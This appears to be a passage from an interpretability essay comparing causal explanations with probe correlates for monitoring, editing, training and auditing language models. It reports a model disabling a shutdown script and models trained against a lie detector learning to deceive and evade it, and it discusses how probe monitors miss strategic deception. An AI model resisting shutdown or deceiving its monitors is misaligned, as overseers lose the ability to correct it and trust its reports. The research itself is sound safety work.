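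This supports the premise that explanations are meant to be used, but it doesn't support dropping causal tests, since subtracting a direction is itself an intervention. The team says the core difficulty of such work is verifying that the behavior came from evaluation awareness and not from a side effect of the edit. The team's list of good proxy tasks includes predicting the results of interventions and finding a small change to a prompt that alters behavior as expected.

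The team applied the same standard in its own study of shutdown, without any access to a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. The researchers tested this reading by changing the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence, and the model then always complied. The pragmatic program gives up the requirement of a complete mechanism, which is a much larger requirement than causal validity.

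### Monitoring familiar inputs and forecasting on new ones

A stable correlate, such as the unread copy B, is enough for monitoring on familiar inputs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that he had "become a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

A monitor like this fails when the link between the correlate and the behavior changes, either because users write differently or the developer retrains the model. It can also fail because the benchmark was too easy. Google DeepMind describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

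The second premise needs more defense for unfamiliar inputs. Defenders of causal explanations usually reply that a cause keeps producing its effect when the surroundings change, whereas a correlate predicts the behavior only while something links the two. People's choice of words linked the keyword to refusals, and that choice changed at the hospital, but B's link to the behavior is built into the network. So a correlate can be enough on unfamiliar inputs too, but an engineer who wants to know in advance whether the link will hold has to know what produces it, which is causal knowledge.

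In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causes predict a model's behavior more reliably than features that only correlate with it. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, first on familiar prompts and then on prompts changed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases, typos or a different currency.

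Their best method uses DAS to locate a variable the model computes on its way to the answer. For each new prompt, it copies that variable into runs on several prompts the model had answered correctly. In the simplest case, it checks whether those runs give the answer the model gave to the new prompt. If they do, the answer came through the usual computation, and the method predicts that it is right. When the currency format was changed in a task about prices, the method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary probe on the prompt's last token. The method did best on eight of the ten kinds of change.

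That comparison changes both the method and the part of the network it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on three parts of the network, which allows a fairer comparison. The table averages the probe's AUROC over their five tasks and ten changes.

| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations outside the located variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |
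| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Variables located by patching | 0.90 | 0.78 |

An engineer would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows on familiar prompts. On changed prompts, the causal variables have a clear advantage, as we would expect if the reply is right. That advantage comes entirely from three of the tasks; the two probes scored almost the same on the other two, a broad set of exam questions and a test of following instructions. Researchers know much less about how models do those two tasks, so they had less of a mechanism to locate.

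A large causal effect doesn't guarantee good predictions, either. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the output when patched but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it answers wrongly. Interpretable labels don't guarantee good predictions. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on a few SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

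Huang and Li can both be right, because Huang and colleagues predict which answers one model will get wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which of many models learned a given rule.

### Editing and steering

An engineer who wants to change a model needs to predict what it will do after the change. A defender of prediction could accept this and say that explanations should also predict behavior after an edit. This would keep the first premise true but make the second false, because an explanation that cites a correlate such as B wrongly predicts what happens when B is removed. The argument works only if "behavior" means the behavior of an unaltered model.

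Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that "find the cause and edit there" can be poor advice for an engineer. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In this method, a researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

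Hase and colleagues next used ROME to overwrite each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, the edit should have worked best for facts that tracing had located at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

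One reason may be that almost every edit worked. The average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Another may be that tracing restores an old answer, while ROME needs only a place from which a new answer can reach the output. When the researchers gave the edit the same task as tracing, recovering the true answer from a noisy subject, tracing results did relate to success. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

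A successful edit at one place in a model is little evidence that the behavior originates there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for training a whole model to find the best possible edit at a given place. In one of their examples, the best edits at random places worked as well as training the full model.

The location of an edit seems to matter more for erasing a fact than for overwriting one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to pick out the parts of a model that extract a fact after other parts have looked it up, and that edits to the parts that do the lookup are more robust. Such claims are hard to judge because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact.

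In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this by choosing the location themselves. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided the people into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from giving the details, but mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back. Even a simple method erased the details and resisted the attacks when it was given the right location. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from targeting the wrong weights. An engineer working on an ordinary model would still have to find the right weights.

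A decision can be hard to change even when researchers know where in the model it occurs. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. For five models on two tasks, they measured how strongly each layer favored the sign the model wrote. In every combination of model and task, this measure peaked in the last quarter of the network for at least 70% of the errors.

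Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "sign direction" from the activations. This corrected between 4% and 93% of errors, depending on the model. The highest figure came from Llama-3.3-70B, where the edit flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems. The same edit did almost nothing in Microsoft's Phi-4, even though the sign decision had been located at least as well in that model. They found that Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers and favors it by a much wider margin than Llama does. In Llama, the edit also turned correct minus signs into wrong ones, so it controls the sign without repairing whatever causes the error.

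A small trial of an intervention is a better guide to its effects than location is. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several ways to forecast whether an intervention on a model's stored knowledge would change the intended behavior without affecting other behavior. The most useful predictor was the model's response to a much weaker version of the same intervention. Forecasts based on it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 in three models.

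A correlate is still not good enough for editing, but causal evidence from one intervention doesn't automatically apply to another. So an engineer who plans to subtract a direction should test that subtraction, at low strength and on both prompts the model already gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

### Training a model against its own explanation

Suppose unit A makes a model give false answers, unit B copies A, and a developer trains the model to lower the reading of a probe on B. Training could switch A off, which would lower the reading and make the answers true. It could also stop B from copying A, which would lower the reading by the same amount but leave the answers false.

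Moving the probe to A would rule out the broken copy, but training might then create a second route to false answers that bypasses A. An explanation that was causally valid when tested may not stay valid, because training changes the network.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They collected about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, trained a probe to detect deception on a small share of them, and used its predictions to help label which answer in each remaining pair was better. The labels usually ranked undetected lies highest, then truthful answers, then detected lies.

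Both outcomes of the thought experiment occurred. Under some conditions the trained models were mostly honest, and under others they deceived in the great majority of their answers and the probe rarely detected it. The result depended on how accurate the probe was, how freely the model could try out its own answers during training, and how closely the developers held it to its original behavior. The deceptive models evaded the probe by changing what they wrote. They couldn't evade it by rearranging their own internals, because the probe always read the activations of the original model.

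In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable case. They rewarded Gemma-3-12B for retracting or correcting its false claims, and used probes on a frozen copy of the model to judge whether it had succeeded. The complete system, which also monitors the model's text and inserts corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. On its own, the trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations than before training. It made about as many factual claims as it had originally, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

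After training, the probes chose good corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues infer that learning the behavior was easier than evading the probe, but warn that more training might reverse this. Their training setup also did not separately reward making things up, whereas Cundy and Gleave's labels favored unnoticed lies.

A correlate can serve as a training target, as long as changing the behavior is the easiest way to change the correlate. A developer can't confirm this from the probe, because the training was designed to lower the probe's reading. Both studies had another language model judge the answers themselves. Without such a check, the favorable and unfavorable outcomes would have looked the same.

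### Telling an auditor why

An auditor can find out how often a model produces a certain result by counting. But asking why the model produced that result in a particular case means asking what would have happened if some fact about the case had been different, and even a stable correlation doesn't show that.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, which the English doesn't specify. It chooses the masculine "el doctor". This might be a grammatical default, or the model might have assumed that doctors are men.

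Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the data they used to interpret it, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "active for doctors" and "active for men" then predict the neuron's activity equally well. If the first is right, the model infers gender from profession, which an auditor might treat as bias, but if the second is right, the neuron only carries information about gender already given in the sentence. The neuron is a cause of the output, but its label is as uncertain as that of the "honesty" feature that might represent formality.

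To settle the question, the auditor needs to test the model on sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not. A written rationale cannot replace this test, because even a high simulatability gain shows only that the rationale would help the auditor predict the next translation, not that it gives the reason for this one.
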